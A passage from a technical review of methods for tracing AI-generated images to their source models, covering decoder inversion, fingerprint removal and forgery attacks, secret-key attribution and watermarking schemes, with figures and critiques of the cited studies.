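If the model made x, both passes change the picture by about the same amount, and the ratio is close to 1. If something else made x, the first pass changes the picture more than the second, because it moves the picture into the range that the decoder can produce. For example, errors of 6 and 5 give a ratio of 1.2, while errors of 15 and 5 give a ratio of 3. A complex picture raises both errors, so much of that effect cancels out in the ratio. Also correcting for the picture's texture removes some of the rest.

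AEDR's accuracy averaged 95.1% on the same eight models. It took 0.68 seconds per image for FLUX, compared with 30.64 for LatentTracer, and it needs only the ability to run the autoencoder, not access to its gradients. It was less accurate than LatentTracer on Kandinsky 2.1 (82.9% against 93.1%). Kandinsky's autoencoder rounds each latent to one of a fixed set of values, which makes exact reconstruction harder. Wang and colleagues also chose AEDR's threshold separately for each model to maximise accuracy on development images. That gives AEDR some advantage over a method with a fixed rule, but not enough to explain the gap on FLUX.

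### Inverting only the final layer

*Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLIPAD, which reduces the search further by estimating only the activations that enter the generator's last layer.

They illustrate the idea with a layer that turns a 2 by 2 grid into a 3 by 3 grid by transposed convolution, with the kernel weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. The layer can produce this output:

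| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 |

The eight outer values determine all four inputs, which are also 0, 1, 2 and 3, and these inputs make the centre exactly 4. If the centre were 4.01, no input could have produced the grid, even though the difference would be too small to see.

Real generators rarely allow such a clean test. The last layer of one GAN in the experiments takes 262,144 activations and produces 12,288 pixel values, so it can produce any picture in infinitely many ways. FLIPAD therefore looks for activations that reproduce the picture and are also close to the generator's average activations z̄:

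minimise ‖G_L(z) − o‖² + λ‖z − z̄‖₁

Here G_L is the linear part of the last layer, and o is the image with the layer's final activation function undone. The second term sums the absolute differences from the average, and λ sets their weight. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution and doesn't need repeated starts. A separate network then learns to detect whether the recovered activations look typical of the generator. It trains on the generator's own images and on either real images or images from one other model.

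Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested FLIPAD on GANs with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Accuracy was above 97% in five of eight cases and between 70% and 90% in the other three. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy was between 90.6% and 92.7% against four other versions. Inversion contributed little to that result, because the same detector reached 89.3% to 92.7% on the raw pixels. A fingerprinting method adapted to the task reached 93.8%. Final-layer inversion took about 7 seconds per image, while inverting all of Stable Diffusion took about 50 minutes.

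Wang and colleagues report that LatentTracer beats FLIPAD by 5 to 8 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 2-base. After rounding, three of their four figures for FLIPAD match those that Laszkiewicz and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the two methods may not have been tested under the same conditions.

FLIPAD comes closest to the research on artifact units because it estimates the activations of individual units in one layer, but it doesn't require knowing what any of those units does. RONAN and LatentTracer require even less, since they use the generator or its decoder as a whole and measure only the final error. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, used the weights to find out what individual units do.

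LatentTracer's test doesn't use the denoising network, so a company can repair defects by changing that network without affecting the test, as long as it leaves the decoder alone. If a company switches off units in a GAN, an investigator should invert the altered GAN, because the original may not exactly reproduce the altered GAN's images.

### Models that share an autoencoder

LatentTracer can't distinguish between two models that use the same decoder. The search would find the same latent and the same error for both, so changing the threshold can't help. Wang and colleagues state this limit and exclude such pairs, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, from their tests. AEDR has the same limit, so either method can at best identify the group of models that share the decoder.

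Livne and colleagues' classifier could tell such models apart, so the limit comes from the method rather than the images. Decoder inversion accepts any latent that reproduces the image, no matter how unlikely a given model is to generate it, and so ignores much of the information that separates the models.

*DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second stage that uses the denoising network. AEDR first finds the family of models that share an autoencoder or have very similar ones, or returns "unknown". The second stage then adds noise to the image's latent and measures how well each model in the family predicts that noise, which is the task it was trained for. The source should predict more accurately and consistently than the other models. The second stage repeats this at several noise levels, puts the errors on a common scale and chooses the model with the lowest total.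 For flow-matching models, it replaces the noise with the quantity those networks predict. On 24 models in six families, plus images from unknown sources, the complete system was right 89.1% of the time.

The second stage is closed-world, so it must assign a picture from a private fine-tuned version of A to one of the known members of A's family.

*Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (2026) also looks for the distinguishing signal in the denoising network. It encodes every picture with one shared autoencoder and compares the frequency patterns in the candidate denoisers' responses.

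A trained inverse can also separate some models. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) reports a test on two autoregressive models that share an autoencoder. The researchers fine-tuned an inverse of the decoder on images the first model had generated from half of the object classes. On the other half of the classes, the inverse recognised all of the first model's images, with a false positive rate of 1% on the second model's images. It had apparently learned which latents the first model tends to produce. The result is encouraging, but it covers one pair of models, and the investigator would have to train a new inverse for each one.

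### Compression, cost and missing weights

These methods set their threshold using images straight from the generator, but most pictures that need tracing have been through other software. Compression changes pixels in ways the decoder can't reproduce, which raises the error and pushes some of the model's own images over the threshold. When Wang and colleagues tested LatentTracer on Stable Diffusion 2-base against version 1.5, its accuracy was about 98% on unaltered images. It fell to 96.5% with the mildest JPEG compression they tried, 89.3% with the strongest, and 78.4% with the strongest blurring. Their results don't cover resizing, which Livne and colleagues list with JPEG compression as a weakness of some earlier attribution methods.

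The investigator could calculate a new threshold from compressed images, but would have to guess how the picture had been processed. A higher threshold would also accept more images from other sources. Even when FLIPAD's training images had gone through the same kind of processing as the test images, its average accuracy on GAN faces was only 81% to 83% with JPEG compression, although it stayed above 98% with blurring or cropping.

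The method is also slow, because the program has to repeat the search for every candidate. At 22 seconds each, 20 candidates take about seven minutes per picture, and 100,000 checkpoints would take one processor about 25 days. Shared autoencoders help, since the investigator needs to test each decoder only once. Albright and McCloskey suggest using a fast classifier first and then inverting only the generator it predicts.

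Testing more candidates also produces more false matches, just as comparing a watermark with more customers does. If 20 wrong decoders each match 3% of pictures independently, about 46% of pictures will match at least one. The investigator can't simply pick the match with the smallest error, because a better decoder has lower errors on all pictures.

New models may also require extra programming. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) had to adapt LatentTracer for all but two of the models in its benchmark because the published code did not support them.

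All of this requires the weights, or at least the use of the autoencoder. If North keeps generator A private, the newspaper has to ask North to run the test. North might have reasons to deny that its service made the picture, and the newspaper couldn't check the answer. Inversion is therefore most useful to outsiders when the weights are public, but that is also when identifying the model helps least in finding out who ran it.

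A provider can make inversion easier by preparing images in advance, and some watermarks depend on inversion to recover the starting noise. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for services that turn one picture into another. The service slightly alters each customer's picture before generation so that a trained network can later recover it from the output. To check a disputed image, the service recovers the input, generates the image again and measures the difference. The paper contrasts this method with watermarking, but the method also relies on a hidden signal added beforehand, so it can't trace images made without that signal.

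### Testing a suspect model instead of a picture

A company may instead want to know whether a rival's service secretly runs a copy of its model. *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called TrajPrint. The "fingerprint" is a model's characteristic response to a chosen input, rather than a pattern in all its images.

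The method relies on a form of diffusion in which the starting noise completely determines the image. The owner hides a 48-bit message in a picture and runs the model backwards to find the noise that would generate that picture. This inversion is slightly inexact and tends to destroy the message, so the program adjusts the noise until the model reproduces the picture with the message intact. It also keeps the noise close to its initial value. Without that constraint and the requirement to reproduce the picture, the adjusted noise could make unrelated models output much of the message too.

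The owner then gives the noise to the suspect model and counts how many bits of the message come back. Guessing would get half of them right. Across five models and 20 pictures each, the correct model returned 97.8% to 99.8% of the bits, and the wrong models returned 52.5% to 59.4%.

A thief might alter a stolen model, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on modified copies:

| Change to the model | Bits recovered |
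|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (three Stable Diffusion models) | 91.6–95.9% |
| Lighter pruning, which removes some of the weights | 91.2–97.2% |
| Heavier pruning | 70.5–86.2% |
| Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely | 89.8–99.8% |

The lowest figure, 70.5%, is for the transformer PixArt-α, and it is still clearly higher than any result for an unrelated model. The paper's text does not match its table. The text puts every result after heavier pruning above 80%, and it gives a different amount of pruning.

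The statistical test is weaker than these gaps suggest. It compares the average share of correct bits, b, with the 50% expected from guessing:

t = (b − 0.5) / (s/√N)

where s is the standard deviation and N is the number of pictures. But every unrelated model scored slightly above 50%. Because t grows with √N, a large enough test would eventually find a "significant" match for an innocent model. In the closest case, with 59.4% of bits correct, ten times as many pictures with the same average and spread would have been enough. Comparing the suspect with known unrelated models would be safer than comparing it with guessing.

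Because TrajPrint tolerates fine-tuning, it helps an owner recognise a modified copy, but a match doesn't establish which version the suspect is running. The suspect's service must let the owner supply the starting noise, which some interfaces for open models allow but many commercial services don't. Adding fresh random noise during generation also weakens the result. The method can't help with the newspaper's picture, because it tests a model that someone can query and gives no information about where an existing image came from.

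## Removing and forging model fingerprints

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far are for pictures that nobody had altered to mislead an investigator. But someone who uses generator A to fake a picture of a burning warehouse has a reason to alter it before releasing it. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez tested how well fingerprints resist removal, which hides the true source, and forgery, which makes the picture appear to come from another source the attacker chose.

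### Fourteen methods under attack

They applied 14 published fingerprint extraction methods to images from 12 generators: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders (an older design in which a decoder turns random latents into images). All 12 were trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, so a classifier could not tell them apart by subject. For most of the methods, they then trained the same kind of small neural network to identify the generator from the extracted features.

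White-box attackers used the tracing system itself to calculate which tiny pixel changes would mislead it, approximating the calculation for methods that don't allow it directly. Surrogate attackers, who knew only the candidate generators, trained a substitute classifier on those generators' images and hoped that changes that fooled it would also fool the real system. The least informed attackers applied one ordinary edit: noise, blurring, JPEG compression or resizing. In the paper, the strongest attackers have full access to the tracing system, although a summary by the University of Edinburgh, where both researchers work, describes them as having full access to the image generator.

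The table gives the share of correctly attributed images on which each attack succeeded. The alterations were too slight to notice.

| Features used (all figures in %) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Removal, white-box | Removal, surrogate | Removal, most damaging edit | Forgery, white-box | Forgery, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by an image classifier (ResNet-50) | 98.5 | 100 | 78.2 | 49.0 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
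| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 94.9 | 100 | 92.7 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| Counts of neighbouring pixel values | 91.0 | 97.5 | 84.8 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| Learned by a frequency-based network | 90.1 | 90.7 | 82.1 | 75.9 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Manifold deviations, learned features | 87.9 | 84.5 | 55.9 | 34.6 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Pixel-value counts across colour channels | 87.3 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 42.4 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
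| Manifold deviations, frequencies | 84.2 | 31.1 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Spectrum averaged over directions | 80.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 94.1 | 57.7 | 18.2 |
| Curve fitted to the spectrum | 79.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Noise residuals | 66.7 | 100 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Manifold deviations, pixels | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Repeating patterns in noise residuals | 39.7 | 100 | 35.2 | 25.2 | 99.8 | 3.7 |
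| Spectrum by ring and direction | 27.1 | 77.4 | 15.1 | 32.2 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Colour saturation | 23.8 | 59.4 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

White-box removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods, and surrogate removal succeeded more than half the time against nine. Against six methods, a single ordinary edit defeated more than half of the correct attributions. The 31.1% white-box success rate against the frequency version of ManiFPT's manifold deviations does not show that the method is robust, because the white-box attackers had to approximate it and did worse than the surrogate attackers, who knew less.

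The most accurate method, the ResNet-50 classifier, correctly attributed 98.47% of unaltered images. White-box attackers removed the fingerprint from every image they tried and forged a chosen model's fingerprint on 99.55% of images. Resizing alone removed the fingerprint 49% of the time on average, but this varied widely between runs.

The residual method uses the noise residuals of Marra and colleagues but replaces their correlation test with a neural network. It was right only 66.67% of the time, but no ordinary edit removed more than 13.5% of its correct attributions. Attackers with white-box access to the system still defeated it every time, so its resistance depends on denying them that access.

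If images that were already misattributed stay that way, the share of images still attributed correctly after an attack is the accuracy multiplied by the attack's failure rate. Under surrogate attack, this share is about 21% for the ResNet-50 classifier (0.985 × 0.218) and 60% for the residual method (0.667 × 0.904). The residual method would therefore be the better choice for an investigator who expects this kind of attack, even though it is less accurate without one.

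### Whether accuracy costs robustness

Yao and Juarez conclude that more accurate methods tend to be easier to attack. The figures only partly support this. Across the 14 methods, accuracy correlates at 0.76 with the success of surrogate removal, but at only 0.25 with that of white-box removal.

Even the 0.76 correlation mostly reflects a gap between two groups. Surrogate removal succeeded at most 35% of the time against the five methods with accuracy below 70%, and at least 55% of the time against the nine above 70%. Within those nine, the correlation is −0.28, too weak to mean much with so few methods. These results give no evidence that each gain in accuracy reduces robustness.

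Some of the inaccurate methods may also look robust because they respond to so little in the image. A classifier that labelled every image "StyleGAN2" would be right for one image in 12, and no attack could change its output. This may explain the results for colour saturation, a method designed to detect generated images rather than attribute them. It is less likely to explain the results for the noise residuals and the pixel version of ManiFPT, which were right about two-thirds of the time.

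Yao and Juarez explain why those two methods resist surrogate attacks, but give no general reason why accuracy should reduce robustness. They suggest that structured residuals are hard to erase without knowing how the system measures them. For the pixel version of ManiFPT, they propose that each generator's images form a tight cluster, and that a barely visible change is too small to push an image out of it. But white-box changes within the same limit succeeded on 91.4% of the images, which is evidence against this explanation. A better explanation, which they also raise, is that changes designed to fool the substitute classifier often don't fool these methods.

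Ordinary edits are easier to handle. In Yu and colleagues' tests, retraining on altered images restored most of the lost accuracy. Livne and colleagues trained their patch-based network on compressed, blurred and resized copies, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered images only from 98.9% to 98.0%. The retrained network relied more on coarse detail. When the researchers removed the finer half of the frequencies from the test images, it was still right 83.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the original network.

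They call testing against deliberate evasion "a consequential open task". Their network is a standard image classifier, like the ResNet-50 that white-box attackers defeated every time, so there is little reason to expect it to resist evasion without further defences. They suggest adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set.

### Blaming an innocent provider

Forgery was harder than removal. White-box forgery succeeded more than 97% of the time against four methods and slightly more than half the time against two, but at most 26% of the time against the other eight. Yao and Juarez point out that removal only has to get an image attributed to any wrong candidate source, while forgery has to get it attributed to a particular one. With two candidates the attacks are the same, and the difference grows as candidates are added.

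Chance may account for much of the surrogate attackers' success at forgery. If an altered image is equally likely to be attributed to any of the 11 wrong generators, forgery will succeed about 9% of the time. Only two methods, the averaged spectrum and the fitted curve, had forgery rates of about twice that or more.

A low success rate gives little protection against an attacker with many pictures. At the 5.7% rate for the ResNet-50 classifier, an attacker who altered 50 pictures would have about a 95% chance of at least one successful forgery, if the attempts were independent. The attacker wouldn't know which forgeries had worked without seeing the system's answers, but could release all 50 pictures.

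The risk also differs between generators. On average, the harder a generator's fingerprint was to remove, the easier it was to forge. The fingerprints of diffusion models and variational autoencoders tended to be harder to remove and easier to forge than those of GANs, although the results for any one generator depended heavily on the method.

Removing a fingerprint can also implicate an innocent company, because a closed-world system always picks one of its candidates. According to Yao and Juarez, it usually does so with low confidence, and an open-world system could return "unknown" instead. Forgery is more dangerous because the attacker chooses whom to blame and aims for a confident match, so an "unknown" option is less likely to help. If the newspaper's classifier attributes the warehouse picture to generator B, the company behind B has to show that its service did not make it. According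 to the University of Edinburgh's summary, attackers could use forgery to blame legitimate companies for harmful images. North could also dismiss a correct attribution to A as a forgery.

Camera analysts have dealt with forged fingerprints for longer than analysts of generative models have. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, describes how someone can copy a camera's fingerprint from its owner's public photographs into an unrelated picture to fabricate evidence against the owner. In 100 trials with simulated cameras, every forged picture scored at least 60, the test's threshold for a match.

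A check called the triangle test can expose the copy. The copied fingerprint contains traces of the particular photographs that the forger used, so the forged picture resembles those photographs more than a genuine picture from the same camera would. If Y is the noise residual of the questioned picture, W_i and W_j are the residuals of two of the owner's photographs, and c is correlation, the test calculates

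T = max over pairs i < j of c(Y, W_i) · c(Y, W_j) · c(W_i, W_j)

and compares T with its usual values for unrelated pictures. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught every forgery. A conventional fixed cutoff would have flagged 13% of innocent pictures, so Geradts recommends setting the threshold from a reference group of pictures. Simulated cameras are simpler than real ones, and Geradts warns that newer forgery methods based on neural networks weaken the dependence that the test looks for.

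It is unclear whether a similar check could work for generators. An investigator can collect someone's public photographs, but a forger can generate images with B and never release them, which would leave the investigator nothing to compare. Yao and Juarez leave open whether forged model fingerprints have detectable traces.

### Attackers who have the generator's weights

Yao and Juarez don't consider attackers who have access to the generator's internals. They argue that someone who has broken into a provider's systems can do much worse than disguise pictures, and that most tracing methods don't depend on one generator's design. The argument about break-ins applies to North's private generator, but not to generators with public weights, whose internals anyone can download.

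No study cited here has measured how a map of the units that cause artifacts or fingerprints would help an attacker or an investigator, so the rest of this discussion is inference from related experiments.

Knowing which units cause artifacts would probably not help much in evading attribution, because Yu and colleagues' classifier was just as accurate on the images with the fewest visible defects.

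A map of the units that cause the fingerprint would be more useful to an attacker, who could alter the generator once and change the trace in every later picture without knowing anything about the tracing system. In a partial precedent, Chandrasegaran and colleagues evaded a detector of generated images by changing only the last upsampling step of a GAN and retraining it.

Fine-tuning a generator without a map of its internals often leaves its family's fingerprint in place. Livne and colleagues ran tests that each left ten randomly chosen generators out of their network's training. Four fine-tuned versions of SDXL were left out in at least one test, and the network flagged only 8% to 37% of each version's images as unknown. A map could show an attacker which parts of the generator to change.

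Switching off units would help less with forgery than with removal, because it may erase generator A's pattern but doesn't add generator B's. If B's weights are also public, the attacker can make the picture with B, and the picture will carry B's genuine fingerprint. Altering a generator also doesn't disguise pictures that already exist.

An investigator could use the same map to look for traces from parts of the network that are hard to change without spoiling the images. They could also switch off the suspect units, generate images from the altered network, and train a classifier to recognise them as A's.

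Access to weights already helps with ordinary edits. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* presents SpCon, which needs only the suspected model's autoencoder and some of its images. Like AEDR, it passes a picture through the autoencoder twice. AEDR reduces the two resulting changes to one ratio, while SpCon compares them in 16 frequency bands for each of the three colour channels:

z = log E₁ − log E₂

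Here E₁ and E₂ are the energies of the first and second change within one band. The 48 values of z form a profile, which the program compares with the profiles of images from known sources. The profile shows which frequencies changed, so an edit that disturbs some bands doesn't obscure the evidence in all of them.

Across seven models and 35 conditions, nearly all of them ordinary edits, SpCon's average AUC was 0.88 when the investigator had reference images only from the suspected model, and 0.97 when the investigator also had images from the competing models. AEDR's average was 0.82. On images that had passed through three social platforms, SpCon's AUC was 0.86 and 0.97 in the same two settings. None of these tests included a deliberate attack.

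What is known about where traces come from only partly applies to attribution. *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023) observes that research on spectral traces has mostly compared generated images with real ones, and less often compared generators with each other. A layer whose traces show that an image was generated may not be the one whose traces distinguish one generator from another.

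When the weights are public, a map probably helps the attacker more than the investigator, because the investigator has to prepare for many possible alterations and the attacker needs only one that works. If North keeps A's weights private, only North can use the map. North could then check that a repair to the generator leaves the fingerprint intact.

### Basing the test on a secret key

Keeping a tracing system private does not stop surrogate attacks, because attackers can train a good enough substitute from images alone. Yao and Juarez (2025) respond in *SPRINT* by making the task itself depend on a secret. The method needs only images from each candidate generator, not its weights or the provider's cooperation.

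For each generator j, the investigator's secret key determines a set S_j of 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256 by 256 image. A network R_j, trained only on images from generator j, takes in a whole picture, compresses it into a short summary, and predicts those 32 values from the summary. Its error on a picture x is

e_j(x) = (1/32) Σ (R_j(x)_s − x_s)², summed over the positions s in S_j

Each network learns how the pixels in one generator's images relate to one another, so its predictions are worse for images from other generators. The system attributes an image to the generator whose network has the smallest prediction error.

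Attackers may know everything about the method except the key. There are about 10¹³⁴ ways to choose the 32 values, so an attacker who builds a copy with a guessed key will almost certainly train it on different pixels. Changes that cause errors in the copy then rarely cause errors in the real system.

SPRINT correctly attributed 99.17% of unaltered images from the same 12 generators. Attackers with a guessed key removed the fingerprint from 0.54% of images and forged a chosen one on 0.10%. Surrogate attackers removed it from 1.02% and forged one on 0.19%, and no ordinary edit succeeded more than 1.24% of the time. The results were similar for six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in their training. Accuracy was 98.83% and every deliberate attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, although resizing removed 2.35% of the correct attributions.

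These tests allowed larger alterations than the earlier evaluation. White-box attackers again defeated the ResNet-50 classifier every time, but they had the real classifier, while SPRINT's attackers did not have the real key. The surrogate attack is a fairer comparison because both systems were hidden from the attacker. It removed the fingerprint 89.8% of the time for ResNet-50 and 1.02% of the time for SPRINT, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference. Yao and Juarez also write in this paper that clean accuracy "is not correlated with robustness", which is hard to reconcile with the trade-off they described earlier.

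They also tried hiding 31 of the 63 frequency statistics in one conventional fingerprinting method from the attacker. The success rate of forgery fell from 99.8% to 14.9%, but removal still succeeded 76% of the time, and accuracy dropped from 93.6% to 77.1%.

To find out how much of the secret an attacker needs, they revealed some of the 32 positions and repeated the attack:

| Positions revealed | Removal (%) | Forgery (%) |
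|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 16.42 | 3.18 |
| 24 | 28.62 | 5.50 |
| 32 | 68.90 | 36.88 |

A small leak does little harm, but SPRINT loses most of its protection once attackers know all the positions. Even in the last row, the attackers had to train their own networks. An attacker who also stole the investigator's trained networks would probably do better.

Yao and Juarez also assumed that attackers never see SPRINT's results for their altered pictures, and did not test what happens if they do. If the newspaper offered its system as a public website, an attacker could submit one altered version after another and keep those that worked. A secret test is also harder to challenge. If it attributes a picture to North, North can't repeat the analysis without the key and has to trust whoever holds the key.

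The method needs a separate network for each candidate generator, so Yao and Juarez recommend it for a known, limited set of generators, not for tracing arbitrary images from the internet. All their experiments used faces. They didn't test cropping, which could cause problems by shifting pixels away from the secret positions.

One suitable use is checking whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. An auditor trains a single network on the approved version and rejects any image whose error exceeds a threshold. With thresholds that accepted 95% of images from the approved version, SPRINT wrongly accepted an average of 2.2% of images from the other five versions of StyleGAN2, none of which it had seen in training. The experiment did not include attempts to disguise the images.

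The researchers who designed SPRINT also designed the attacks on it. A limited literature search found no independent test, and according to the paper, its code is still being prepared for public release.

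## Watermarks built into an image generator

A fingerprint can't distinguish between North's customers, so North needs a different mark for each account to trace the customer who asked for the image of the burning warehouse. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how film studios hide a different mark in each copy they distribute, so that they can trace a leaked copy to whoever received it. An AI provider can add such a mark at several points, from the training data to the finished file.

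### Where the mark enters

The earliest place to add a watermark is the training data. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Yu and co-authors published in 2021. The developer puts a watermark into the training pictures, and any GAN trained on them produces pictures that also contain it. Other researchers later found that this also works with diffusion models. Changing the watermark requires retraining the model, so the method is useful for recognising a model but of little use for telling customers apart.

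A developer can also change the weights of a trained model. Stable Signature (2023) fine-tunes the decoder of a latent diffusion model until a separate network, the extractor, can read a fixed message from every picture. WOUAF, by Kim and co-authors (2024), adjusts the decoder's weights according to a customer's string of bits, so the developer can produce a new marked copy of the model without retraining.

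Other schemes leave the model's weights unchanged and mark the starting noise. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the noise's Fourier transform, and Gaussian Shading converts an encrypted message into noise. Luo and colleagues note that Tree-Ring's mark holds a single bit. It can therefore show that a provider's model made a picture, but it can't identify the customer who generated it.

The mark can also go into the latent just before decoding, or into the finished picture. SynthID, the most widely used scheme, marks the finished picture, so it is not strictly built into the generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind wanted one mark for all of Google's current and future models. A mark tied to one model's design would have required a separate detector for each model or version, or one detector trained to cover them all. Google DeepMind accepted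 that marking a finished picture always changes it slightly and takes extra time.

Where the watermark is added matters most when the model's weights are public. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* that if the watermark is added to the finished image, anyone running an open model can avoid it by deleting one line of code. If the watermark is in the weights, the user has to alter the model itself.

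### A different decoder for every customer

Fei and colleagues consider a company that gives each customer a copy of its model. They want every picture from a copy to contain that customer's string. (They call these watermarks fingerprints.)

The developer first inserts an extra module into the decoder. The module contains normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's activations and then apply two adjustable numbers. In its usual form, such a layer computes

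y_u = γ_u · (r_u − μ_u)/σ_u + β_u

where r_u is the activation of unit u, μ_u and σ_u are the mean and spread of its activations, and γ_u and β_u are the adjustable numbers. In an ordinary network, training fixes these two numbers for good. Here, small networks calculate the layer's numbers from the customer's string, so a different string gives a slightly different decoder.

The developer then trains these small networks, the decoder, and an extractor together. Training rewards pictures that look good and let the extractor recover the right string. During training, the developer also repeatedly perturbs the weights in the direction that most harms recovery, so that the mark is more likely to survive if a customer later fine-tunes or prunes the copy.

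To serve a new customer i, the developer draws a string m⁽ⁱ⁾, calculates the module's numbers without further training, and ships the resulting copy. To check a suspicious picture, the developer runs the extractor and attributes it to customer i if enough of the bits match m⁽ⁱ⁾. Fei and colleagues report that their extractor recovers more than 99.5% of the bits correctly.

This scheme adjusts individual units, each with its own γ_u and β_u, but the developer never learns what any unit does. Training finds a combination of small adjustments whose effect on the image is detectable by the extractor but invisible to a person. The same is true of Stable Signature, which adjusts the decoder's weights so that an extractor can recover the watermark.

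### A message in the starting noise

TraceMark-LDM, a method by Luo and colleagues, hides the customer's string in the random numbers that generation starts from. The program draws these numbers from a Gaussian distribution, as it would for any picture, then rearranges them so that the pattern of positive and negative values encodes the string. The model denoises and decodes the latent as usual, with its weights unchanged.

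Luo and colleagues expect no loss of quality because shuffling doesn't change the set of numbers. They show that independent Gaussian values have the same joint distribution after a random shuffle. But their argument covers shuffles that ignore the values, and this one depends on their signs. The argument applies here only if the message bits look random from one picture to the next, so reusing a message could make a customer's pictures more alike. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) cites a similar result for Gaussian Shading, where reusing one key reduced the variety of pictures from the same prompt.

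To read the message, the provider runs the generator backwards. It uses the encoder to turn the picture into an approximate latent, then reverses the denoising steps to estimate the starting noise. The provider reads the message from the signs of the estimated values and compares it with every customer's string.

The estimate is never exact. When Luo and colleagues inverted the original latent directly, the errors mostly fell between −0.6 and 0.6. An error of that size can't change the sign of a value above 0.675 or below −0.675, which covers about half of all Gaussian values. In practice, the provider has only the picture, not the original latent, and decoding and re-encoding add further error. The large values still kept their signs more than 95% of the time, but only about 70% of the time in distorted pictures. Luo and colleagues therefore store information in single large values and in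 groups of smaller, less reliable ones. They also fine-tune the encoder so that a distorted picture maps to nearly the same latent as the original. The decoder stays frozen, so the pictures customers receive don't change.

Repetition can compensate for unreliable signs. A 64 by 64 latent with four channels has 16,384 values, far more than the number of bits in a customer's string. If a scheme spread each bit over 15 values, and each value had an independent 70% chance of keeping its sign, a majority vote would recover the bit 95% of the time.

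The scheme runs the whole denoising network forwards to make the picture and backwards to read the mark, and doesn't require knowing what individual units do. Detection requires the network itself, so a newspaper without A's weights couldn't read the mark. Inversion is also slow, which Gowal and colleagues consider a drawback of such schemes because they expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than generators.

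### Marking the latent

Rebuffi and colleagues' method, DistSeal, adds the mark at the last step before decoding. If z is the finished latent and m the message, a small network W calculates a change to the latent, and the decoder D turns the result into a picture:

z_w = z + ε·W(z, m), x_w = D(z_w)

The number ε sets the strength of the mark. During training, a program crops, compresses and otherwise alters each marked picture, and an extractor tries to read the message from the altered version. A second network tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, which pushes W towards changes that are hard to notice.

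The latent is much smaller than the picture, so marking it is up to 20 times faster than marking pixels. The table compares the two methods on 50,000 pictures from a diffusion model, using 64-bit messages. The model's FID without any mark was 10.66.

| Where the mark goes | FID | Bits correct, unaltered (%) | After geometric edits (%) | After combined edits (%) | Average over all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
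| Pixels | 10.84 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Latent | 11.42 | 99.8 | 91.6 | 84.3 | 95.2 |
| Latent, same change for every picture | 11.29 | 97.7 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 91.8 |

The version in the last row, where W ignores z, was less robust in every test, so fitting the watermark to each image makes it more robust. The pixel watermark was the most robust of the three, by the widest margin when several edits were combined.

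DistSeal can also move the mark into the weights. The developer fine-tunes the decoder so that an unmarked latent produces the picture that a marked latent would have produced:

L = L_rec(D₀(z_w), D(z)) + λ·L_w(E(D(z)), m)

Here D₀ is the original decoder, D the new one and E the extractor. The first term measures how far the new decoder's picture is from the marked one, and the second measures the extractor's error in recovering the message. Stable Signature uses only the extractor to train the message into the decoder, while DistSeal also gives the decoder a marked picture to copy. The developer can instead continue training the diffusion model on marked latents until it produces them. In both cases the message is fixed, so everyone who downloads the model gets the same one, and the watermark identifies the model but not the user.

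### Marking a generator from outside

All the schemes that use noise, latents or weights require access to the generator's internals. Yossef and colleagues found a way to mark pictures from a closed generator without altering any of them. For each prompt, their program requests N candidate pictures. An image encoder summarises each picture's content as a short code, and a secret key assigns every possible code a score F between 0 and 1. If n_c candidates share the code c, the program picks the code with the highest value of

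log F(c) / n_c

and returns a random candidate with that code. Averaged over all possible keys, each candidate has the same 1/N chance of selection, so the returned pictures follow the generator's normal distribution. To test a picture later, the program calculates its code and checks whether the score is suspiciously high. Compression or cropping usually leaves the content alone, and with it the code.

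A watermark added by choosing one of N candidate pictures can't be detected reliably from a single picture. The program can return a flagged picture only if the detector flags at least one candidate. If the detector flags a share q of ordinary pictures, the chance of this is at most N × q. With 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector will find at most 3.2% of marked pictures. Detection improves when evidence from several pictures is combined. With 32 candidates, the AUC was 0.920 for one picture and 1.000 for ten. With OpenAI's GPT Image and eight candidates, it was 0.978 for groups of five.

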